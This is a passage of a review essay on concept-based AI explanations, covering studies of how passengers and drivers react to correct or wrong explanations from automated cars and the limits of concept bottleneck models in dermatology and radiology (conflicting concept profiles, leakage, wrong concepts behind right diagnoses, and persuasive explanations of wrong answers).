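GapFormer beat the full concept model in all four comparisons, but did worse than the version with 100 concepts in three of them. The error for city distances was 0.02 metres with 48 random concepts and 4.21 metres with all of them, so another random draw of concepts might well change the ranking, and it would be risky to conclude much from it.

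Echterhoff and colleagues also showed short clips to crowdworkers, who counted how many of the model's top three descriptions were correct. By majority vote, at least one was correct in 94% of the city clips and 90% of the highway clips. But the individual votes imply that only about 58% and 52% of the descriptions were correct, respectively. Even a correct description may be a poor reason. For example, when the gap to the next vehicle was small, the model's typical concepts included "cars in the front lane", which is also true when the gap is large.

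BDD-OIA, a dataset that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, pairs street scenes with four possible actions, such as stopping or moving forward, and 21 reasons, such as a red light. A model trained on it can learn to give reasons that people find sensible for a scene. But the model may not choose its action for those reasons, because the labels it learns to reproduce record what annotators thought.

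Both are now mainly of historical interest. CW-Net has since put concepts into the planner of a real car, and other developers have moved from fixed lists to sentences. Wayve's LINGO-2 (2024) comments on its driving, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A sentence can describe a situation that nobody thought to put on a list. However, if the path can also depend on parts of the image that the sentence leaves out, the sentence is not a bottleneck.

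### Three people who need different things

What an explanation should achieve depends on what its reader can do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scale of automation, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car can drive anywhere). At level 2 the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. At level 3 it does most of the driving and may ask the driver to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver within a defined area, so everyone inside can be a passenger.

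A safety driver testing a level 4 car is a special case because they are trained, can consult engineers and can repeat a drive. An explanation that makes them suspicious is often useful, as the low cyclist score was for CW-Net's driver.

An ordinary driver supervising a level 2 system has the same duty to step in, but without the training or the engineers. Reassuring this driver is dangerous because it can make her less attentive. For example, an attentive driver might catch nine of a system's ten dangerous mistakes. If weeks of sensible, true explanations relax her so that she catches only seven, the number of uncaught mistakes triples, even though almost every trip is more pleasant.

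A passenger in a level 4 car has no such task, so feeling calmer is a benefit in itself. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that the aim should be trust that matches the car's abilities. Passengers still decide whether to get in, and those who trust the car too much might use it in conditions it was not designed for, such as extreme weather.

### On the road with a hidden driver

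*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested mixed-reality displays that added graphics to passengers' view in a real car. The displays showed what the system had detected, where it was directing its attention, or both, and appeared either constantly or only when the traffic was risky. Showing what the system had detected improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though these displays gave no reasons for the car's actions. Limiting explanations to risky moments seemed most useful when passengers were overwhelmed with information.

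In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) conclude more broadly from this work that passengers need to understand what the car is doing more than why. They also found that displays of detected objects built trust better than heat maps of the network's attention. This fits the complaint that medical heat maps show which area of an image mattered but not what the model detected there.

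In this research, AI models generated the explanations but did not drive the car. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes the 2023 study as a road test with a "wizard experimenter". In such a test, a person drives while the passengers are led to believe that the car is driving itself. The method is safe and lets people experience a real road, but the displays cannot explain why a human driver braked. This limitation matters little for measuring how passengers feel, though it would matter a great deal to a driver who wanted to use the display to predict the car's next mistake.

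### When the explanation is visibly wrong

A car that names what it has detected will sometimes name the wrong thing. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers would be happier with explanations too vague to reveal such errors. Thirty-nine people in Oxford took three simulated rides in virtual-reality headsets, each about four minutes long, in varying order. On one ride, the spoken explanations used only general words, such as "vehicle" and "road user". On another, they were specific, and one of the 22 was wrong because it called a car a van. On the third, they were specific, and 12 of the 24 were wrong. The car drove safely on all three rides.

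| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. Frequent errors made them about 1.1 points more anxious than either of the other rides did (p = 0.003 and p = 0.01). Passengers could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and they pressed it an average of 4.9 times during the ride with frequent errors, compared with 1.6 times during the ride with one error.

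The wish to take over, by contrast, was already half a point higher with accurate specific explanations than with vague ones. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) treated this difference as a real effect in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, an earlier report on what appear to be the same participants. In the later analysis, the only significant difference was between the vague ride and the ride with frequent errors. Perhaps details prompt people to check them, which is tiring for a passenger but may be what a supervising driver needs to do.

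A participant's comment in the study's preprint (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) fits this idea. Frequent false explanations led this passenger to supervise the car, though they had no controls. They wrote after the ride that they had wanted to look at the buildings but "could not really do that", because they were making sure the car decided correctly.

A separate program, not the system that drove the car, generated these explanations. It predicted the car's action from the simulator's data and, when the prediction was right, listed the features that had counted most in its calculation. When the prediction was wrong, it used hand-written rules instead. The researchers then edited the sentences and deliberately added the errors. Each type of explanation was also given on a different route through the simulated town, so differences in traffic may have affected the ratings. Every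 ride had explanations, so the study couldn't test whether any of them was better than no explanation.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of different routes by showing people the same drive several times. Their 232 participants, mostly young adults in the United States, watched simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds online. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, with explanations that the researchers had scripted, spoken aloud and displayed on the dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

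| | Action and reason correct | Only the reason wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between columns were highly significant. The last row surprised the researchers because participants marked the driving down by up to 2.3 points even though it was identical. Doubly wrong explanations that would have led to a crash if the car had acted on them reduced confidence by almost half a point more than the other doubly wrong ones. Colley, Rädler and colleagues, in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, saw something similar in an online study in which 216 people watched a recorded drive with graphics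 added to the windscreen. Those who disliked the graphics also thought less of the car's abilities.

Kaufman's participants may have been reasonable to lose confidence. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the pedestrian's movements badly next time, even if it braked correctly this time. Their loss of confidence would be justified if the explanation showed what the driving system had detected, but not if a separate program had introduced the error, as could happen in a design like the Oxford one. Passengers can't tell which has happened, so an unfaithful explanation can make them distrust a good car.

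Good explanations might also make bad driving look better. For a supervising driver, this error is more worrying than judging good driving too harshly because of a bad explanation. Kaufman and colleagues could not test this because their car always drove properly, but they cite earlier work in which explanations failed to win people's trust when the car performed poorly. That is only partly reassuring, because a driver who waits for visibly poor driving may have little time left to correct it.

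People could spot these errors by looking at the road, but errors in an explanation of an x-ray are much harder to spot. Participants also saw all three versions of each drive, which probably made the errors stand out more than they would on a single trip. The choice between relying on the car and taking control was hypothetical, so the study measured stated preferences rather than actual behavior.

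### When the car should keep quiet

An accurate explanation can still be a nuisance. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with one that spoke selectively. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, sat in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car while watching the road or using a phone. The researchers had recorded the messages and chosen in advance how the selective car would handle each of six events. It announced an emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds, and said nothing about the other three events.

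| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Spoke every time | Spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Selective speech was less intrusive and somewhat more appropriate, but less useful. Usefulness fell when the car stayed silent about an event, but not when it delayed the message. When a pedestrian crossed while the passenger was already watching the road, usefulness fell from 4.71 with a message to 2.39 without one. Even a message about something plainly visible can inform a passenger, because it shows that the car has detected it. One participant said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

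For the emergency vehicle, both cars played the same message at the same moment, but participants rated it as more of an interruption from the selective car (2.46 against 1.90, p = 0.036). This difference shows roughly how noisy such ratings are. The overall gain in appropriateness was about the same size, so it deserves some caution, but the drop in interruption was much larger.

The average ratings also hide a large difference between participants. Those who had trusted automated cars before the experiment judged the selective car's behaviour much more favourably than those who had not (correlation 0.79). Silence suits people who are already at ease, while nervous passengers seem to want the commentary. A taxi could let each passenger choose whether to hear it. But if supervising drivers had the same choice, the most trusting of them could switch off information that might make them doubt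 the car.

### Too little time to read

*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected explanations written from the driver's point of view for 1,103 video clips, with ratings of how necessary an explanation was. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* reports that people in that study wanted explanations most in emergencies and near-crashes. Drivers who have to act at those moments have the least time to take in an explanation, which is a harder problem than annoyance.

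A typical sentence from the Oxford experiment, "Stopping because motorbike is crossing my lane", has seven words and takes 2.8 seconds to say at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 38 metres. The computer also needs time. Echterhoff and colleagues' model produced about one result per second on minute-long highway sequences, including data preparation. A warning of "motorbike" alone would arrive sooner, and a driver looking at the road could probably work out the rest.

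Drivers don't always prefer the explanations that help them drive best. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a simulator study with 39 participants, Wang found that drivers preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they got it. Koo and colleagues had earlier found the opposite pattern. According to Kaufman and colleagues' summary, drivers in that experiment preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* draws a different conclusion from the same experiment, that a steady stream of explanations can overload and distract drivers. The right amount of information probably depends on how much else is happening.

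The form of the message also affects how well drivers take over. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* (2023) compared ways of explaining why a driver had to take over. Speech generally led to the best takeovers, followed by text or symbols on the instrument panel, while coloured light in the cabin had little or no effect. Drivers can listen to speech while looking at the road. But this ranking doesn't show how much the reason adds to the alarm. That would require comparing "Take over", the equivalent of a bare diagnosis, with "Take over, sensor failure" to see whether the reason leads to better driving.

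Earlier explanations avoid some of the time pressure. Kim, Hwang and colleagues cite two experiments in which people trusted a car more when it explained an action beforehand than afterwards. More trust isn't always the goal, and *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations have not reliably produced it. The more practical benefit of an early message is that it gives a supervising driver time to disagree. "Changing lane to the left because vehicle stopped on my lane" is useful if the driver still has time to see a motorcycle coming up on the left and cancel the manoeuvre.

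The car can't give such a preview before a sudden stop, and the reason may be more useful once the car is parked. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* suggests keeping a record of actions and explanations for analysis after a trip. The record would mainly help investigators, but a driver could use it too. If she learned in the evening that her car had braked three times for a vehicle that wasn't there, she would know what to watch for the next morning, much as the safety driver did after repeated runs on the test track.

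## When the concept readout is itself misleading

Checking the named concepts against the image reveals only some of the faults in a concept explanation. A passenger who is told that a van is a car can see the mistake through the windscreen, and a clinician who reads "irregular streaks" next to a picture of a mole can look for the streaks. But sometimes every concept is right and the diagnosis is still wrong, or the diagnosis depends on something the display leaves out.

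### The same signs, different diagnoses

Derm7pt is a public collection of 1,011 dermoscopic images that researchers often use to build concept models for melanoma. Each image comes with a diagnosis and a value for each of the seven features on a melanoma checklist: pigment network, streaks, pigmentation, regression (areas where the lesion has faded), dots and globules, blue-whitish veil, and blood vessels. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) grouped the images by these values and found 305 combinations, or concept profiles. Fifty of these profiles included both melanomas and other lesions.

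A rule that uses only these concepts has to give every lesion with the same profile the same diagnosis. If ten lesions share a profile, and six are nevi and four are melanomas, the rule can get at most six right by answering "nevus" for all of them, however powerful the network that detects the concepts.

To find the ceiling for a whole dataset, count the lesions with the commonest diagnosis in each profile, add up these counts and divide by the number of lesions:

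$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max(m_k, o_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of melanomas with profile $k$, $o_k$ is the number of other lesions with that profile, and $N$ is the total number of lesions. In Derm7pt, a rule can correctly classify all 705 images in the 255 profiles with a single diagnosis, and at most 226 of the 306 images in the 50 mixed profiles. The ceiling is therefore (705 + 226) / 1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "not melanoma" would score 75.1%.

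Although the ceiling is 92.1%, the conflicts involve more than half of the melanomas (136 out of 252). A rule that catches every melanoma must label all the mixed profiles as melanoma, which produces 170 false alarms. The ceiling is probably lower for new patients. The profiles with a single diagnosis contain fewer than three images each on average, and a profile with only one image cannot show a conflict, so more images would probably reveal more mixed profiles.

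Finer diagnoses lower the ceiling further. *DermKG* (2026), a system that links skin diseases to their visible features, gives a ceiling of 77.6% for sorting lesions into nine categories and 38.9% for naming one of 113 diseases. In its database, 29 of the diseases have exactly the same concepts as at least one other.

When the recorded features are correct, a clinician can't catch a wrong diagnosis by checking them against the image. She has to notice something that is not on the list or know more about the patient. The display could help by giving a probability instead of a single diagnosis. For the ten lesions above, "40% melanoma" would be accurate and would show her that the concepts leave the diagnosis uncertain, which "nevus" does not.

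### Wrong labels and shared blind spots

Some of the conflicts in Derm7pt may come from faulty annotation. Nápoles and colleagues show two lesions for which the only recorded feature is hairpin-shaped blood vessels. One is a seborrhoeic keratosis whose vessels do have this shape. The other is a melanoma with irregular areas of bleeding and vessels that look fragmented. The researchers suggest different values for the melanoma's vessels and pigmentation, but say that dermatologists would need to confirm them. A clinician could detect this kind of fault because the readout lists hairpin vessels that the image does not seem to show.

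They state that no bottleneck model that reduces each concept to a definite value can exceed 92.1% on the full dataset, and that any model scoring higher must be using hidden information. The same pair of lesions shows that this holds only for models that reproduce the recorded concepts. A model that detected the melanoma's irregular vessels would contradict the labels, which are wrong, but it would give the two lesions different profiles and could diagnose both correctly.

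As a remedy, Nápoles and colleagues tried two ways of removing the conflicting images:

| | Images | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1,011 | 252 | 759 |
| Without any images from mixed profiles | 705 | 116 | 589 |
| Without the non-melanomas from mixed profiles | 841 | 252 | 589 |

Nápoles and colleagues trained 19 networks on each reduced dataset. The best diagnosed 90% of the test images correctly after the first kind of removal and 85% after the second. But the team had removed conflicting images from the test sets too, and a clinic can't turn away patients whose lesions have an ambiguous profile. The second method also teaches a model that these profiles always mean melanoma, although 170 of the 306 lesions that had them were something else. The team considers new expert annotations the most solid solution, and mentions adding concepts that would separate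 the mixed profiles. Both are expensive, but they address the cause of the conflicts instead of removing the images that show them.

New annotations will not help if the experts overlook the same signs again. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, another widely used dermatology dataset. Among patients with the same disease, annotators had marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked it in half of the images of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of the images of dark skin. A model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images.

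Some of this difference may be real, but redness is also harder to see on dark skin. A clinician who misses it is unlikely to notice the mistake by looking at the image again, and if the model has learned to make the same mistake, its concept readout will match her reading.

### More in the score than in the word

A model can get past the limits of its concept list through leakage, the extra information that concept scores can carry beyond their names. Suppose a display reads "grey patterns: present" whenever the score is above 0.5. One lesion scores 0.62 and another 0.58, and the second part of the model computes

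$$z = 50 \times \text{score} - 30$$

This gives 1 for the first lesion and −1 for the second. The logistic function converts these to melanoma probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the model diagnoses the first lesion as a melanoma and the second as a nevus. The display shows the same reason for both. A dermatologist who reads only the word might conclude that grey patterns pointed to melanoma in the first lesion, but she couldn't tell why the same sign led to the opposite diagnosis in the second.

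Trying to correct the model makes things worse. If she agrees that the second lesion has grey patterns and sets the score to 1, $z$ jumps to 20 and the model becomes almost certain of melanoma, even though she has only confirmed what the display already showed.

The difference between 0.62 and 0.58 might be legitimate, for instance if the second lesion's grey is fainter. Or the score might reflect the lesion's border, which has nothing to do with grey patterns. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts both as leakage, which it defines as all the information about the diagnosis that the graded scores add to the plain values "present" and "absent". Suppose half the lesions marked "present" are melanomas, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. If half of these lesions score 0.62 and the other half score 0.58, and 73% of the first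 group but only 27% of the second are melanomas, knowing the score reduces the uncertainty to 0.84 bits, so the leakage is 0.16 bits.

Soon after Koh and colleagues revived bottleneck models, researchers showed that a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the knee x-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model, using its own score for that concept, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. This was nearly as good as its error of 0.42 with all ten concepts, so the score must have carried much more than the one concept. When they trained the model's two parts separately, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79,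 about what one concept should allow. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) also traced the problem to extra information in graded scores.

Newer work measures how much leaks. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this formula for each concept:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, $I(c_i; y)$ is how much knowing the concept's true value reduces it, and $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ is how much knowing the model's score for the concept reduces it. If the true value reduces the uncertainty by 20% and the score reduces it by 30%, the leakage is 0.10.

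A low leakage figure does not guarantee a faithful explanation. On synthetic data, *Measuring What Matters* reports average leakage of about 0.05 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.11 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. Another design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak, so high concept accuracy does not guarantee a faithful explanation either.

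*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the right answer, so if accuracy stays high, the model is using something other than the labeled concepts to get its answers. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators, leaked strongly because its second part used class information contained in the graded scores.

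The simplest repair, used by Nápoles and colleagues, is to round every score to a definite value before it reaches the second part of the model, and to stop diagnostic errors from influencing how the first part learns to score concepts. The two lesions with grey patterns would then get the same diagnosis, as their readouts suggest they should, but the model would lose the information it used to tell them apart. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), restricting a model to its bottleneck can make it substantially less accurate if it previously had access to outside information. When the concept list is incomplete, developers may have to choose between a less accurate model and one whose stated reasons are incomplete.

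A clinician can't detect leakage by looking at the image, because both lesions have grey patterns and the display correctly shows them. At best, she might notice that lesions with identical readouts keep getting different diagnoses, but she would have to remember or compare many cases.

### Right diagnoses with wrong concepts

A model can also reach the right diagnosis while misreading the image. The first DKFZ melanoma model needed only two signs to diagnose melanoma, so if it detected three and one was not in the image, the diagnosis would be the same. Two mistakes can also cancel out.

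*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach a correct diagnosis using wrong concepts. It tested models on five kinds of medical images, including skin lesions, knee x-rays and blood cells. Most of the models used concepts one at a time and stopped when there was enough evidence. With the most reliable earlier method, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept. In one example, four methods correctly diagnosed the same melanoma, but three of them used one or two wrong concepts.

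Longer explanations have more opportunities to go wrong. If each concept has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, an explanation with five concepts contains an error 41% of the time, and one with two concepts 19% of the time. ReCAP, the method that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues propose, aims for fewer and more reliable concepts:

1. A concept predictor classifies each concept as present or absent, or gives no answer if it is too uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much the result varies.
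2. ReCAP selects the concept whose answer should best separate cases with different diagnoses.
3. It updates the probability $p_y$ of each diagnosis and computes $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, which is near zero when one diagnosis is almost certain. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.18, and 98% and 2% give 0.04. For skin lesions the limit is 0.05, so ReCAP would select another concept in the first case and stop in the second.
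4. At the end, it removes any concept that it can leave out without changing the diagnosis or noticeably changing the probabilities.

| Average over five datasets | Most reliable earlier method | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with at least one wrong concept | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Concepts per explanation | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Correct diagnoses | 83.8% | 85.8% |

Part of ReCAP's improvement comes from showing fewer concepts. In a simulation where every concept was equally error-prone, its explanations were more often free of errors only because they were shorter. On real blood-cell images, it also did better than methods that used the same number of concepts, so it must have selected more reliable ones there.

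The removal step is harder to judge. On a set of 200 skin images, it raised the share of explanations without a wrong concept from 65% to 81%. Removing these concepts is defensible because the diagnosis doesn't depend on them, but it also hides the model's misreading of the image, which might have made a clinician suspicious. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also point out that a removed concept may have influenced which concepts the model selected next.

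A model can get the diagnosis wrong even when its explanation contains no mistakes. On the knee x-rays, 90.4% of ReCAP's explanations contained no wrong concept, but only 74.8% of its grades were right. So at least 15 in every 100 x-rays got a wrong grade even though the concepts were all correct. A radiologist who checked those concepts and then accepted the grade would have been misled.

A clinician can often detect a wrong concept by looking for the sign in the image. This works best for signs that specialists agree on, and they disagree on many of those in the DKFZ studies. She also has little reason to look when the model's diagnosis matches her own. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues have not yet tested ReCAP's explanations with clinicians.

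### Covering parts of the image

A program may report a correct concept while relying little on the part of the image that the concept describes. For example, it might report a normal optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, because most eyes in its training data had one. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by covering parts of retinal images and recording how the concept scores change.

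They divided each of 40 images into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different regions blacked out. For every version, they subtracted the new concept score from the original one. If the score for blood vessels falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when most of the vessels are covered, the change of 0.4 suggests that the score depends on them. A similar fall after covering an area without vessels would be suspicious. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's area was covered and how much its score changed.

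They also added a date or an NHS logo to the images and checked whether the same regions still mattered. They calculated stability by dividing the number of regions that mattered both before and after the change by the number that mattered before, after or both. If seven regions mattered in total and three of them mattered both times, stability would be 0.43.

The team audited MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about them. The ranges cover four datasets:

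| | MedSAM, faithfulness | Vision-language model, faithfulness | MedSAM, stability with logo | Vision-language model, stability with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.17–0.38 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither system was reliable for every concept. The vision-language model's answers about vessels depended on the image fairly consistently, but its answers about the optic disc were only weakly correlated with the disc, and none of those correlations was statistically significant. A single reliability score for the whole system would hide this difference between concepts.

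The test is rough because vessels run through most of the retina. Covering more of them usually covers more of the image, so the score may change simply because the image is damaged. Black patches also don't look like anything in a real eye. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may be unrealistic and that the results don't prove that a concept caused a model's output. Their study included no clinicians.

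An ophthalmologist cannot detect this fault from a single image, because a readout that calls a normal disc normal looks correct. She would need a tool for covering the disc and running the model again, or results from someone who had done that test. Outside testers may not always be able to provide such results. For example, Mollapour and colleagues had to leave out the commercial model Gemini after their repeated queries appeared to trigger the provider's restrictions.

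### Showing where the concept is

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that links each concept to a visible region, so that a user can check the location as well as the name. It uses an image generator of the kind that produces artificial faces:

1. One network turns the medical image into a code from which the generator can reconstruct it.
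2. The bottleneck model predicts the concepts from this code.
3. To locate a concept, the program changes the code to make the concept stronger or weaker and generates new images.
4. It compares these with the first reconstruction and marks the pixels that change most consistently as the concept gets stronger or weaker.

If the marked region for "grey patterns" lies on a hair or on healthy skin, a dermatologist can see at once that something is wrong. The DKFZ display also outlined a region for each sign, but its model learned from outlines drawn by dermatologists. The newer model needs only the concept labels, so it is easier to extend to other diseases.

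Its concept predictions were about as accurate as those of the best comparable models, with average F1 scores of 63% for skin lesions and 39% for chest x-rays. If precision and recall were equal on the x-rays, about six in ten detections would be wrong, an error rate not much better than that of the self-driving car's concept classifier.

Marking a concept's region on the image makes it easier to spot when the model has misread the concept or confused it with something else. Readers cannot detect a mixed profile or much of the leakage this way, because the grey patterns may be exactly where the display marks them. The marked region may also be inaccurate, because it shows what changed between two generated images, and the generator may not reproduce every detail of the original.

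Fang and colleagues use only selected pictures to show how accurate the regions are. They could have measured this accuracy for skin lesions, since they used the DKFZ team's outlined images. They also did not test whether clinicians who see the regions catch more mistakes than those who see only the names.

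## Do people notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer?

Showing clinicians where a concept appears in an image, or how sure the model is about it, prevents a misdiagnosis only if they then reject the wrong answer. Few experiments appear to have tested directly whether they do, by making the named concepts right in some cases and wrong in others. In the experiments that deliberately put errors in a car's explanations, the participants were passengers, who could check the explanations against what they saw on the road. The first DKFZ melanoma experiment, by Chanda and colleagues, could not show whether explanations made clinicians agree with wrong diagnoses more often, because the AI made too few mistakes.

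The best evidence therefore comes from related kinds of explanation. Sentences that name clinical findings are the closest in content to concept explanations. But a language model can write a plausible sentence for almost any answer, whereas a concept bottleneck model has to compute its answer from its concept scores. Experiments with such sentences can therefore show how people react to named findings, but not whether a more faithful explanation would have helped them notice a wrong answer. Heat maps are less similar because they don't name findings.

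### Accurate reasons for a wrong finding

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) scored an AI's suggestions and its explanations separately. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest x-rays but were mostly not radiologists. For each of 80 x-rays, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each participant saw 20 x-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions, and it was right 70% of the time.

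The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they described signs much as a radiologist would, including their location and severity. The model wrote each explanation after choosing the finding.

Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each written explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation can describe an image accurately even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but its explanations still got high ratings. Similarly, a bottleneck model can identify every concept correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis.

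Across all the x-rays, participants' average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the text for a wrong finding was relatively accurate, they agreed with the AI about ten points more often than they did without an explanation.

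Text had the opposite effect when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, probably because they were less inclined to question a bad sentence than a bad heat map. Overall, they agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text and an average of 63.8% with the other displays, a difference of less than one x-ray in 20.

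Heat maps had a larger effect on whether people doubted the AI, helping in some cases and hurting in others. They lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong finding or a poor map accompanied a right one. Text and heat map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the answer. The paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. But a clinician with a real patient doesn't know whether the explanation and the answer match in quality.

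Participants' preferences predicted these effects poorly. They ranked text highest and heat maps lowest, and guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and several of the differences in accuracy only just reached statistical significance, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation. 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest x-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was usually wrong on two of them. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical x-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those with typical x-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct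 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The boxes also led physicians to adopt the advice faster, whether or not it was right. Both groups were about equally confident and rated the advice about equally useful, so physicians who saw the boxes may not have realised that the boxes were affecting them. Every physician got some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

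### Skin photographs, lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images that had the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

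| Change in lay people's accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in persuasiveness. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the explanation improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the displays were not significant, but the extra harm from written explanations of wrong predictions was significant (p = 0.035).

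Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised accuracy by about 12 points more than poor heat maps did, so lay people seem to have been persuaded as much by the form of the text as by its content. Xu and colleagues suggest that viewers have to work out what a heat map means, whereas text gives them a complete story. Text can also change what people see, so someone who has just read "irregular border" may look at an ambiguous edge and find it irregular.

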